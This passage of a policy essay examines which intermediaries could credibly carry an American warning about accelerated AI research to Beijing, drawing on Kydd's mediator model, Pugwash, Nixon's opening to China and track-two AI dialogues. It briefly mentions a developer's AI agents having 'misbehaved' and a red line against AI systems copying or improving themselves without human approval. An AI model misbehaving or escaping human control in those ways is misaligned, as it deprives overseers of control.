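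The recipient may also be unsure whose views a message contains. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. In May 2003 its ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington a proposal for wide-ranging talks that he believed Iran's leaders had largely approved. American officials said they could not tell how much of it came from Iran and how much from the ambassador, and they did not pursue it.

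### Why a friend may be more convincing than a neutral

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) gives a reason to doubt the usual advice to choose a neutral messenger. In its model, two parties are bargaining, and one doesn't know how willing the other is to fight. A mediator with better information can prevent a war, but only if the uncertain party believes the mediator.

For example, suppose a state can demand either 80 or 50 of a prize worth 100. A resolute opponent would fight over a demand for 80, while any opponent would accept 50. A mediator who cares only about peace will say that the opponent is resolute even when he thinks it unlikely, because the smaller demand removes the risk of war. The state knows this and ignores him. A mediator who wants the state to do well would encourage the larger demand whenever it seemed safe, so the state can believe him when he advises the smaller one.

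Similarly, a body that wants AI development to slow down has a reason to endorse a warning about AI even if it has doubts. Suppose Chinese analysts again start with a 10% chance that the US government has found a dangerous acceleration, and that such a body would endorse 90% of true warnings and 60% of false ones. Its endorsement alone would raise their belief to only 14%. A friend of China that wanted Chinese developers to succeed might endorse 70% of true warnings and 7% of false ones, so its endorsement would raise their belief to 53%. The friend has to be able to check the claim, though. If it endorsed true and false warnings equally often, its endorsement would not change their belief.

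### The Pugwash scientists

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They included Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist. The Pugwash conferences continued throughout the Cold War, and many of the scientists who attended also advised their governments.

At the unofficial conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested monitoring a nuclear test ban with sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each other's countries. Khrushchev took up the idea in December, when he officially offered Kennedy three such stations.

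Informal talks did damage in the same negotiation. Khrushchev also offered two or three inspections a year, because conversations between Americans and Soviet officials had led him to believe that Washington would accept about that many. Washington officially wanted eight to ten. The following April he complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who was carrying messages for Kennedy, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and now looked foolish. The two governments never agreed on a number, which is one reason the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

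Pugwash also helped to change Soviet views on missile defence, but slowly. American scientists argued at a conference in early 1964 that defences would drive each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Kosygin, still rejected that argument in 1967, and the two governments did not limit missile defences until 1972. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists' contacts across the Iron Curtain influenced Soviet policy on both subjects. If so, much of the persuasion came from Soviet scientists who had heard the American case and repeated it at home. Soviet leaders had less reason to suspect them of working for Washington than they had to suspect American scientists.

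### Pakistan and the opening to China

Richard Nixon wanted to restore relations with China and asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to tell Beijing so. Yahya delivered the message there in November 1970. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, said that earlier American messages had come from various sources, but this one came "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head". He said he took it seriously because Washington knew that Pakistan was a great friend of China.

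The reply reached the White House on 9 December, about four weeks after Yahya's visit, when Pakistan's ambassador dictated it to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. In April 1971 Zhou invited an American envoy, and in July Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing from Pakistan.

Yahya's friendship with China fits Kydd's result, but it was probably not decisive. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, so Beijing had its own reason to want better relations with Washington. Yahya also needed only to convince Zhou that the message was genuine, and no Pakistani official had to judge a technical claim.

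Pakistan, the messenger, also had its own interests. In March 1971 Yahya's army began killing civilians in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, on an enormous scale. In late April Nixon wrote to his officials that they should not squeeze Yahya, partly to protect the channel, though he also had other reasons to favour Pakistan over India. A go-between for an AI warning could expect favours too. If Washington relied on Singapore, for example, it would be awkward to enforce November's rule on chip exports strictly against Singaporean data centres.

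### What Beijing did with American intelligence on Ukraine

In the three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials met Chinese officials about half a dozen times, showed them intelligence on the Russian build-up and asked China to dissuade Putin. Unnamed American officials told the New York Times, which reported the meetings on 25 February, that the Chinese doubted an invasion was coming. They also said that after a meeting in December, Washington obtained intelligence that Beijing had given the information to Moscow, saying that the Americans were trying to sow discord and that China would not interfere with Russia's plans. Nobody outside government has seen that intelligence.

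If the account is right, Washington chose Beijing as a messenger that Moscow was likely to believe, but Beijing itself did not believe Washington. Kydd's result covers only the step from the messenger to the recipient. A friend of the recipient may also change the message to suit the friendship, as Beijing did by adding an accusation about American motives. Washington should therefore not tell a friend of China anything on day 0 that it wouldn't tell Beijing directly.

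### The unofficial AI talks between Americans and Chinese

Diplomats use the term "track two" for talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI safety between China and Western countries in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The count comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

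The longest-running unofficial dialogue is probably the one on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence, says in a Brookings transcript (2025) that he has led the American delegation. The teams met in neutral countries, and two private foundations funded the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

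David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue explores ideas, not policies, and that governments have "total deniability" about the results. In August 2024 the participants published a shared glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that the exercise helped each side understand why the other defined a term differently. An entry for AI acceleration would help on day 0, since Washington and Beijing could otherwise disagree about whether "doubled" refers to test scores or finished research.

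The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists rather than security experts. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists among the signatories of its statements Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The dialogues took place near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

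The Beijing statement comes closest to this subject. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The American developer in the invented case would not have crossed this line, because people still approve and supervise the work. A government that waited for a breach would miss most of the trend that an acceleration notice describes.

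*Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a summary of the Venice statement in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the statement's main requests as emergency preparedness, safety assurances from developers, and independent research on verification. The scientists wanted an international body to bring together national safety authorities and get states to adopt basic measures, including registering models and setting tripwires, which are warning levels that trigger action. The text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also calls for incident reporting and contingency plans. A tripwire for automated research could give a government a reason to send a notice, but the scientists did not specify one or say which foreign governments should be notified.

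Other dialogues cover AI along with broader subjects. The National Committee on US–China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, academics and people from industry attended, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Participants at a more general meeting in May 2026 thought stabilising the relationship was the most realistic near-term goal (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026). Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, took part in several talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing last summer, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

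### Who hears about these talks, and what reached official policy

No participant can commit a government. Many of the Chinese participants work at state universities and research institutes that advise ministries, so Beijing can expect to hear what was said. Many of the American participants are former officials now at private institutions, who brief interested former colleagues. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages with the talks less than its predecessors did.

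The best-documented case of an idea moving into policy concerns the military talks that China suspended in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that the US side used track-two meetings to float ideas about the talks. Officials then took the ideas into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to resume the talks.

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, goes further, saying that the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of unofficial discussion. The subject did come up first in the unofficial talks, but Shanahan took part in them, and both presidents had good reasons to make such a statement anyway. Xiao also called for better communication about major AI incidents some months before the September agreement on an incident channel. That shows agreement among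 experts but not that governments were following their advice. Nothing comparable has yet happened with AI acceleration.

Participants may also overestimate how willing governments are to cooperate. Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate 12 topics for official talks. Those who had taken part in earlier official dialogues gave only two topics better than even odds of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Those from unofficial, or track-two, dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic. An American scientist could therefore return from Beijing and report in good faith that the Chinese were receptive when the ministries were not.

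These meetings are also too infrequent for urgent messages. The fourteen rounds between October 2019 and June 2026 were about six months apart on average. A warning held for the next round would wait three months on average, and in that time the American developer would make progress that ordinarily takes six months.

### The available go-betweens in 2026

A go-between can carry a message, and it can also vouch for the contents. Neutral countries are suited to carrying messages. After the United States killed Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Washington and Tehran exchanged messages through the Swiss embassy, and the Swiss did not have to judge whether either side was telling the truth. Washington and Beijing have embassies and an incident channel of their own, so they would need a neutral country to carry messages mainly if one of them stopped answering, as China did in 2001 and 2023.

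To vouch for an acceleration notice, a go-between would need the trust of the recipient and the ability to examine the evidence.

| Go-between | Accepted by Washington? | Accepted by Beijing? | Could it check the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes, as a host and a partner in AI testing | Yes, as a host | In part, with help from the developer |
| Britain | Yes | For talks, but not as a neutral judge | Better than any other candidate |
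| Switzerland | Yes, as a host and a carrier | Yes, as a host | Little; it has strong universities but no national AI testing institute |
| UN panel and dialogue | It voted against the panel and sent a working-level official to the dialogue | Yes | Only against published research |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No; it is not a founding member | Yes, as founder and host | No record of testing |

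Neither government has publicly named any of these countries or bodies as a messenger on AI, so the answers about whether a government would accept one are based on how that government has treated it so far.

Singapore looks like the best meeting place. It has an AI safety institute, and in 2025 it brought American, Chinese and other researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. But it sells computing power to both sides, and Beijing might wonder whether Singapore would contradict Washington while its data centres depend on American licences.

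Britain's testers are the most capable, but Chinese officials would expect Britain to support its ally, the United States. By Kydd's reasoning, Britain would be a better messenger from Beijing to Washington. If British testers examined evidence from a Chinese laboratory and endorsed Beijing's warning, Washington would find the warning hard to dismiss.

In February the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States voting against. The American representative called the panel and the accompanying global dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China spoke in favour of the panel but wanted it to concentrate on helping poorer countries build their own AI abilities. In its first report, the panel found that the length of software task AI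 agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Beijing supported the panel, so Chinese officials would find it awkward to dismiss that general trend as American propaganda. But the panel reviews existing research and reports once a year, so it could not examine a secret finding within days. Its co-chairs also refuse to recommend policies, for fear of politicising the evidence, and would probably not want to endorse one government's warning to another. The global dialogue, which all 193 member states can attend, meets next in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that.

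China's alternative moved beyond a proposal on 16 July, when 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington would gain little by sending Beijing a message through an organisation that Beijing hosts, and many other governments might hear it too. Pakistan could still carry a private message, but it could not tell Beijing whether an American developer had really doubled its pace.

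### A Chinese scientist as the messenger

Some Chinese scientists have both Beijing's full trust and the skill to judge the evidence, a combination that none of these countries or bodies has. On day 0, Washington could send the notice through the official channel and offer to show part of the evidence to two or three scientists chosen by Beijing, perhaps from those who already know their American counterparts through IDAIS. They could take part in joint tests in Singapore and report in Chinese to their government within a week, before Washington's correction on day 10. They could not confirm the doubled pace that quickly, but they could judge whether the model did the kind of research the notice described and whether its agents misbehaved as reported.

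Washington would have to choose the tests on the assumption that Beijing would learn everything the scientists saw. The scientists would also be taking a risk, because colleagues at home might accuse them of helping the Americans hold China back if they endorsed the warning. Public praise from Washington would make that accusation more damaging.
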